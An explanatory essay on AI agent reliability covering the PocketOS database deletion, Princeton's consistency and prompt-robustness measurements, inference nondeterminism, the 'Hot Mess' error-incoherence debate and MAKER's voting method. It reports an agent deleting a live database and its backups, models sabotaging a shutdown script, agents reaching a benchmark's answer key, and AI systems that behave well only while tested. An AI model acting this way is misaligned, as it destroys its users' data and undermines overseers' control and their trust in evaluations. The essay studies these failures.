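A company can lose its data when an agent asks too few questions. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that customers lost reservations and new signups, and that some could not find the records of people arriving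 to collect their cars.

Reports differ on whether the agent misread an order or acted unasked. Ji and colleagues treat the case as an underspecified instruction. In their account, the agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and reached the live system because the instruction did not restrict it to the copy. Other accounts have the agent deleting the data on its own initiative. Its later confession to violating its principles, quoted in Live Science's headline, fits that version better, since an agent can only violate principles it has received. But a model writes such a confession after the event, as a plausible reply to an accusation, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. A July 2026 report describes another agent that mistook a live database for a test one.

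Naming the exact system might have prevented the deletion if the order was incomplete, but better wording would probably not have helped if the agent acted unasked. A block outside the agent would have worked in either case, because a single call erased both the data and its backups. Crane complained that the industry connects agents to live systems faster than it builds the safety architecture for them.

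Ji and colleagues propose building such a block into the operating system, where it would hold destructive commands until someone outside confirms them. A similar confirmation button would have saved the mail in the inbox experiment. If the block covers only deletions and other irreversible actions, it produces few requests, so whoever receives one has more reason to read it.

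## The same order repeated and reworded

Even when an order is complete, an agent can handle it differently if it is repeated or reworded. An agent might cancel one customer's subscription correctly on Monday, then fail on Tuesday when another customer sends the same message. It might also understand "cancel my subscription" but mishandle "end my plan". Consistency is how reliably an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Prompt robustness is how reliably it still succeeds when an order is reworded without changing its meaning. Most benchmark scores measure neither, because they come from one run of each task in one wording.

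A team at Princeton University measured both. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, from small ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA, with 165 questions that most people can answer, but only after several steps of web browsing, reading files or calculating.
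- τ-bench, where the agent works in an airline's customer service, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

The protocol gives each agent the original order five times and then five paraphrases of it. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so that the software always took the most probable token. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran on their defaults. In separate runs, the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data.

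### A score for repeatability

For each task, let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never solves it, because the result is the same on every run. It scores 0 if the agent solves it half the time, and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if the agent solves it in four runs out of five.

An agent that is right 80% of the time gets a low score because the score measures how often two runs agree. Both runs succeed with probability 0.64 and both fail with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. Two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. The formula rescales agreement linearly so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, which puts 68% at 0.36.

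The first version of the study used a formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online scoreboard. Four readers reported the mistake independently, and the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects it. That version also closes three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including a file with the answer key in a directory they could open.

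In the corrected results, outcome consistency runs from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 models. At the lower end, two runs of the same task end differently about a quarter of the time. The individual models' τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The protocol sets five runs per task, but these scores are possible only with three. For example, GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% is 62 of 78 runs. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives that percentage. With three runs, every task with mixed results scores 1/9, so the number of such tasks can be calculated from the consistency score.

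| Model | Released | Successful runs (of 78) | Tasks with mixed results (of 26) | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16 | 7 | 0.761 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 47 | 6 | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62 | 5 | 0.829 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 runs and Haiku failed in 62, yet their consistency scores differ by only two tasks. GPT-5.5 solved the same 18 or 19 tasks every time. Haiku failed the same 16 to 18 every time, so its results were repeatable but not useful to an airline. Averaged over both benchmarks, Haiku is more consistent, scoring 0.80 against GPT-5.5's 0.71, although it succeeded in only 16.7% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 71.1%.

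Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern more widely, with smaller models often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. For Haiku, a simpler explanation is that it fails consistently. A consistency score is informative only alongside a success rate, and it doesn't show whether the failed runs all make the same mistake.

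The agents also took their actions in a different order from run to run, though the mix of actions was similar, and every model scored higher for the mix than for the order. Cost, time and number of calls typically varied by about 20% to 40% of their average between runs of the same task, judging by their scores. This variation can make it harder to budget for an agent or check what it did.

### Two years of releases

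Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of new models brought large gains in success but only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts whether it succeeded. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

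Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 models, while success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%. The reliability gains look small partly because the weakest model already scores near 0.7, which leaves little room for improvement on the scale. The best model's distance from a perfect score (0.13) is less than half the worst model's (0.31).

Of the 0.18-point difference between the bottom and top models, about 0.14 comes from the confidence part of the score, 0.03 from consistency and less than 0.01 from robustness. Newer agents are better at estimating how often they are right, but not much better at getting the same result twice.

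Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. These scores combine results, routes and costs. An agent can take far more routes when it searches the open web to answer a question than when it uses a booking system, which accepts only a few kinds of action.

### Why identical copies diverge

Even at temperature zero, copies of a model often write different texts from the same input. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match word for word less than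 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, and the two continuations must have been almost equally probable. The 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 split many more times later.

The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and the second 4 is lost the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token, and when two tokens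 are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of the additions would change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab found that a common explanation, that the order depends on which of a graphics chip's many cores finishes first, is mostly wrong. Its researchers repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got results that were identical to the last digit. The calculations a model needs to write text seldom if ever depend on which core finishes first.

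The main cause is the number of other people using the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides the arithmetic among the cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size, so a different size changes the sequence in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the rounding. Users can't see or control the batch size, so someone who sends the same order twice can receive two different answers.

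The remedy is to divide the sums the same way regardless of batch size. For example, the software usually splits a sum over 1,000 items into as many equal parts as it needs, perhaps four of 250. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the size of the parts, so the same sum always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With its modified software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

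The fix slows the machine down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first modified version and 42 seconds after some improvement. The company had not put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the work with a version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Anyone who runs their own model can install such software, but a customer who uses a model over the internet depends on the provider to do so.

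Wording Feynman's birthplace differently does no harm, but an agent acts on what it writes. If one copy searches for "Queens" and another for "New York City", they read different pages and their histories diverge. Reasoning models can diverge even before they act. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in their early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the final answer. It also reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can change a model's responses, so two copies of a model may disagree because they run in different data centres.

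Rounding is probably not the only source of variation in the Princeton results. Reasoning models still sampled their output at random. GAIA agents used the live web, which can change between runs, and τ-bench uses a simulated customer whose messages may vary.

Removing the variation between runs would not make an agent more successful. Suppose an agent solves a task in 80% of runs, and an engineer makes the software perfectly repeatable. The agent will then solve that task every time or fail it every time, depending on small details of the input, and a paraphrase can still reverse the result. Its outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 1, but its average success over many such tasks stays at about 80%.

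### Reworded orders

Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness as an agent's success rate on paraphrased orders divided by its success rate on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that solves 60% of tasks in their original wording and 51% when they are paraphrased scores 0.85.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. For the main results, it imitated hurried typing, with missing capitals, abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes. One GAIA question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the latest census. One paraphrase of it ends "latest census pls".

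Prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 on the tracker and averages 0.86, so the agents lost about a seventh of their successes when orders were reworded. All 15 models scored higher for failing tools than for reworded orders, ranging from 0.81 to 1.00 and averaging 0.97. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since the models handle real technical faults well but do worse after superficial changes in wording.

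The comparison is less surprising given the size of each disturbance. In the paraphrase runs, every order was reworded from beginning to end. In the fault runs, 20% of tool calls ran into a simulated problem such as a timeout, but according to the study's pseudocode, the software around the tool then retried up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovering on successive tries. The agent saw an error only if all three retries failed, or in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes 20 calls would see no errors in about two runs out of three. The results show that rewording does harm, but they are weak evidence that agents cope better with broken tools than with new wording.

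Some of the measured harm is also due to chance. Because the score can't exceed 1, a paraphrase run that happens to go better than the original doesn't offset one that goes worse, so the average would fall slightly below 1 even if wording made no difference. The scores for failing tools are affected in the same way, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of scores.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning. In a more heavily reworded set, which the main results don't use, GPT-4o turned a passenger's wish to leave after 11 am into a firm condition, "nothing before 11 AM please". It also turned three checked bags into three bags "with me", which could be hand luggage. One of the Eiffel Tower paraphrases asks directly for the population of Paris, so the agent can skip the first steps of the task. When a paraphrase loses a detail, the agent receives an incomplete order, so a failure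 doesn't show whether it is sensitive to wording.

Wording mattered much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Most recent leading models lost little on τ-bench, though GPT-5.2 lost about an eighth of its successes. GPT-5.5 lost nothing there, and its average over the two benchmarks implies a score of about 0.90 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the right one anyway. On the web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may type a different search, and every later step builds on what it finds.

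Some sensitivity to wording is unsurprising, since a paraphrase is a different input to the model. Training makes the replies to two equivalent orders more similar, but doesn't guarantee that they match. The capped score also doesn't show how weak an agent is. Claude 3 Haiku got a perfect prompt robustness score on τ-bench because it did no worse with paraphrases than with the original orders, but it failed the original orders four times out of five.

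### How much wording still matters

Early language models were far more sensitive than this. For *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitals, spacing and the marks between a question and its answer. On some tasks, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The model was given a few worked examples in its prompt and was much weaker than any leading agent of 2026.

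Some recent tests find that wording has little effect on whether agents succeed but a large effect on how much reasoning they write. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, gave 24 programming tasks to six large open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5, using 18 versions of the instructions and, in the main experiment, two harnesses. One version told the agent to work out several approaches, compare them and implement the best. With it, the six open models wrote 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning but succeeded in 95.2% of runs, compared with 96.5% for the plain order. The agents typically worked out about three extra approaches and discarded them.

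Asking agents for great certainty had a similar effect. They rechecked settled facts and reran tests that had already passed, in one case six times. Across the whole study, runs with the most redundant checking cost 18 times as much as runs with none and succeeded no more often.

Most of these versions request extra work, so the study can't show how agents react to a change of wording alone. Its closest test repeated the task word for word within the order, which made the order longer without changing its meaning and had almost no effect on cost. The tasks also made it likely that the study would find little effect on success. The agents solved nearly all of them, and each came with tests the agent could run, so an agent that misunderstood the order had a chance to find out. Few of GAIA's questions offer such a check.

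The choice of harness mattered more than the wording. With the same model, task and instructions, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as PI.DEV, the other harness, mainly because it sent a much longer fixed text to the model and took more turns.

Wording did affect success in a small follow-up with an unclear task. Instructions to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop did no harm on clear tasks. On the unclear task, agents with these instructions failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, while agents with the plain order failed in none. The missing requirements were in a project file that the agents told to stop early never opened. Five runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the cause is clear from the logs. Weinberger and Hozez therefore recommend that any instruction to save effort also tell the agent to look for evidence in the project when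 the task is ambiguous.

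## Whether failures are scattered or consistent

When an agent fails the same task twice, it may have made the same mistake both times or two different ones. The Princeton consistency score counts both cases as agreement. The difference matters to anyone who runs many copies of an agent, because extra copies help only if they don't all make the same mistake.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI failures are mostly consistent or scattered. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and were interested in the question because of safety. A capable AI that fails the same way every time might be pursuing a goal nobody intended, while one that fails differently each time, which they call a hot mess, isn't pursuing any steady goal.

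### Bias and variance

Suppose an office needs eight boxes of paper. One agent orders ten boxes on every run, and another orders six on half its runs and ten on the other half. Both are always wrong by two boxes, so both have an average squared error of 4. Statisticians split this error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between each result and the agent's average. The first agent gets ten boxes every time instead of the correct eight, so its bias is 2, its bias² is 4 and its variance is 0. The second agent averages eight, so its bias is 0, but its individual results differ and their variance is 4.

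Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. For a set of questions, they divide the summed variance by the total error.

The options in a multiple-choice question have no average, so the researchers turn each answer into a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Say the correct answer is A. One model always chooses B, and another chooses B, C and D equally often. The squared distance from the list for B, (0, 1, 0, 0), to the correct list, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 2. It is the same for C and D, so both models have an error of 2. The first model's error is all bias. The second model's average list is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so its bias² is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 and its variance is the remaining 2/3. Its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore one third. The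 rest of its error is bias because it consistently fails to choose A.

This version is called the Brier score. For most of their multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues use a logarithmic version, in which the error is −log of the probability the model assigned to the correct option. They report similar trends with both.

### Thirty attempts at every question

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models also answered safety questions about topics such as being switched off. In addition, they tried to fix bugs in real software, and the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed.

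In the last, artificial task, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. That point is known exactly, so the models' errors can be cleanly divided into bias and variance.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions, on every task. To check whether this was because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was about as accurate, but its errors were much more scattered, and the same was true of the software repairs. But when the researchers raised the models' reasoning settings, accuracy improved and scatter fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4.

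Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. In the artificial task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

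Pooling answers reduced the scatter. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If variance starts at 60% of the error, for example, pooling eight answers cuts the total error roughly in half, and variance is then only 16% of what remains. Further pooling can remove at most that 16%. Pooling is also hard to use for actions, since an agent can't average an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, with other attempts.

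### The inference about accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude that as AI systems take on longer and harder jobs, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Part of their reasoning is that small random deviations add up over a long run unless something corrects them, and that many actions in the world can't be undone. They also argue that a language model doesn't naturally work towards a fixed goal. Developers have to train it to do so, and that may be no easier than training it to have the right goal.

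They don't claim scattered failures are safe. They also expect a model to pursue the wrong goal consistently if its developers mistakenly trained it to. They therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Some of the vending-machine breakdowns, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's email to the FBI, were accidents rather than competent pursuit of a hidden aim.

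### A ratio that can rise while errors fall

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent by the paper's measure, although it almost never makes a mistake.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out how this affects the study's results on size. They ran Hägele and colleagues' code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column applies the Brier formula to the same counts.

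| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, logarithmic | Error-incoherence, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

On the logarithmic version of the incoherence measure, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score, while one that makes the same mistake eight times out of nine gets a low score. This version averages the attempts by multiplying their probabilities, which puts almost all the weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias disappears and every error counts as variance. The Brier version has the same tendency to a lesser degree.

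Graham and colleagues show that error-incoherence over a set of questions is roughly the number of attempts that depart from the model's usual answer divided by the number of wrong attempts. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The weaker model gives the same wrong answer to five questions every time and gets each of the other five right eight times in ten. It makes 60 errors and departs from its usual answer 10 times, so its error-incoherence is about 17%. The stronger model always gets five questions right and gets each of the others right nine times in ten. It makes 5 errors, all of them departures, so its error-incoherence is 100%, although it departs from its usual answer half as often as the weaker model.

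The ratio correctly describes the stronger model's errors, since all of them are occasional slips. Hägele and colleagues meant it to measure what errors look like, not how often they happen, so a rising ratio is not a sign that models behave more erratically as they grow.

Graham and colleagues then measured the scatter in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right. They tested the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on the hardest fifth of MMLU, where Hägele and colleagues had seen error-incoherence rise with model size. On all four measures, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA.

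This objection is weaker against the finding about length. The longer and shorter attempts at a question were about equally accurate, so a change in accuracy can't explain why the longer ones had more scattered errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a second post on LessWrong, suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning may make more of the options look plausible than a short one. The scatter would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them. The experiment can't rule this out, because it didn't control how long each attempt ran.

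### Whether a wrong answer reveals a goal

RobertM's larger complaint was that these experiments reveal little about goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has high bias, but it may not know the chemistry. The smallest models in the artificial task missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, and nothing suggests they were aiming somewhere else. He also accused the paper of exploiting the everyday meaning of "incoherent" and of presenting the mixed results on model size selectively. He pointed out that for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

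In the thread under the post, one of the paper's authors accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. That author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The original abstract used "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author who had proposed the hot mess theory in a 2023 blog post, apologised for sloppiness in the paper's blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He replied that a model with very little bias would be safer, since any unintended goal it pursued would differ from copy to copy and over time. On size, he said that more intelligent systems had more scattered errors in two of three settings. These were the artificial task and a survey from his 2023 post, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people,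 organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The survey is weak support, because the second group judged how well each one's behaviour fits a single set of goals, which is a different property from the variance of its errors.

The two sides also disagreed about AI systems that behave well during tests and pursue another goal afterwards. Sohl-Dickstein said such a system's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of its behaviour after the tests. During them it would make few errors, and those would look scattered, so measurements like these wouldn't detect it.

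Another commenter gave the best argument for the study's relevance. A very capable system with a wrong goal would usually know which action serves that goal best and take it each time, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. The commenter still thought the paper offered "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right because the paper's tests were largely exam questions and software repairs.

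### Newer models

The models in the study were at the frontier in summer 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Graham and colleagues used a different method to test 16 chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 short, clear questions 20 times each and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. On average, a model took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

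They had chosen questions with one clear reading and an answer that matters, because even a perfectly steady model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. In an earlier experiment, for example, models often sabotaged a script that would shut them down before they finished a task. Other researchers found that this largely stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Some of the scatter in answers to Hägele and colleagues' safety questions may have a similar cause. When asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

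Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4 different positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while ordinary GPT-4.1 gave one. But Graham and colleagues asked chat models short questions, which don't test the finding about long runs. They used no agents, and they switched off or limited reasoning in the models that offer it.

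Studies of agents suggest that scattered and consistent failures are both common. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks across 11 families of leading models. On some tasks, an agent took the wrong path and failed every time. On others, it succeeded in some runs and in the rest drifted away from the sequence of tool calls that successful runs tend to share. The drift was gradual and didn't come from a single early mistake, which would help explain why longer runs have more scattered failures. That conclusion assumes differences between runs of a task are due to chance alone.

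More capable agents may also vary less. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on 50 software faults, with five attempts at each fault. A Claude model was the most consistent from run to run, and a Llama model was the least. On an initial ten tasks, the Claude model had solved 58% and the Llama model 4%.

Consistent mistakes remain common in some kinds of work. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, three times on each of 300 pictures. The models had to follow paths through each picture and report a sequence of eight colours. When two of a model's runs failed on the same picture, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, matches would almost never occur by chance.

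## A million steps without an error, and whether unreliability can be engineered away

Voting can remove mistakes that differ from run to run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million steps without an error. The team built MAKER mostly at Cognizant AI Lab and announced it in November 2025. It used a small, cheap language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini.

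The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Apple had tested leading reasoning models on the same puzzle. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, and almost always failed with more.

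### How MAKER works

MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Software passes these to the next call. The input is therefore about as long at the millionth move as at the first, which prevents context rot.

For each move, MAKER also calls the model repeatedly with the same input until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if the move and the resulting position both match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues set *k* to 3.

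Finally, the software discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or departs from the required format, and asks again. An ordinary harness would try to repair a badly formatted reply, but Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such replies often came from a model that had become confused. About 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones. In one long reply, the model made an early error about which disks it could move, went in circles, and raised the possibility that "the stacks are not as we think."

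Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It helped mainly on moves where the model tended to err repeatedly. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long or malformed replies, and rejecting them reduced it.

### The chance that a vote is right

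Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because scattered wrong answers would split their votes. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

*p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*

Now turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one, and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is

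*p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*)

The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times the second, whatever *w* is. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has exactly one such mirror image, so the right answer is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely to win as the wrong one. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

P(vote is right) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The chance of getting through *s* moves without a mistake is this number to the power *s*. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the 20-disk puzzle works out as follows:

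| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a vote goes wrong | Wrong moves expected | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

If the model is right 99% of the time, each additional vote of lead divides the error by 99 and adds only about one call per move, so a job 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The actual model was more than 99% accurate. At 99.9%, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless run.

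The vote has to happen at every small step. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two attempts would almost never match exactly, because each would contain several different mistakes. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, voting on 1,000-move answers at 99% accuracy per move would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

The mathematician John von Neumann published the general idea in 1956, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He proposed running several copies of each part of a computation, on components such as vacuum tubes, and taking the majority result. In his design, the component that takes the majority can also fail. With three copies, the scheme works only if components fail less than one time in six, and the final output is never more reliable than the last component. MAKER avoids that limit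 because an ordinary program counts its votes.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a similar theory for agents that check each other's work, and treats MAKER as a loose instance of it. The theory assumes that the checks are sound, and it doesn't cover debate between agents, where messages can be confident and wrong.

### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues put the winning strategy in every prompt. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from finding one, and they say that breaking an unfamiliar job into small enough steps remains an open problem. In a first attempt at this, agents proposed ways to split up a multiplication and voted on them. With enough votes, the system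 multiplied five-digit numbers without a mistake and got about 95% of six-digit problems right.

A language model can write a short program that solves Towers of Hanoi without calling a model. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, the engineer Marc Brooker (2025) argues that whether a model can play the game matters less than whether a system built with models can. He had asked Kiro, a coding tool, to build a Towers of Hanoi game, and he thinks such a system clearly can play it. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code would work but defend the puzzle as a test. MAKER's method would be worth its cost on work where a model has to read something at each small step and each step has one definite answer, such as sorting a million invoices by type.

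Many steps in agents' work have no definite answer. In the paper-buying job, if the order names "the Leeds office" and the company has two, a vote picks the more popular reading, which may not be the manager's. Some steps also matter more than others. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies a five-step tax task, in which an agent classifies the transaction, finds the jurisdiction, looks up the rate, checks for exemptions, and decides whether the buyer must account for the tax. A wrong classification can bias all four later steps. If ten agents then voted on the tax rate, they would all start from the same wrong classification, so their agreement would not show that the rate was right.

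The formula also requires the model to be right more than half the time on every step. Even with an average success rate of 99.9%, a run would probably fail if one step had a success rate of 40%, because more votes on that step would make the wrong answer more likely to win. MAKER had the most difficulty at move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg with the top disk last, and one peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In two of the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the first number, 14, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

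The same misreading produced two different answers, because one reply put disk 13 at the front of the list and the other put it at the end. The software counted these as separate answers, which probably helped the right answer win. When Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples, the right answer's lead kept growing. They found no reason why this move was harder than the others, and they suggest rewording the prompt between votes to reduce such shared errors.

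### How often copies make the same mistake

Errors on the Hanoi moves were close to independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, the model got no move wrong both times. A model that errs about once in a thousand moves makes about ten mistakes in each run, and if particular moves had caused most of them, several would have recurred.

Copies of a model repeat each other's mistakes much more often on harder judgements. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. They treat each judgement as the sum of a part that all voters share, such as a feature of the case that misleads everyone, and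 a part specific to each voter. The correlation *ρ* is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part.

When the same model judged a case several times, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority of three such votes hardly improved the results. Between openly available models from different families the correlation was still about 0.6. Under this model, even a committee of unlimited size keeps an error rate of

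Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 14%, compared with 20% for one voter alone.

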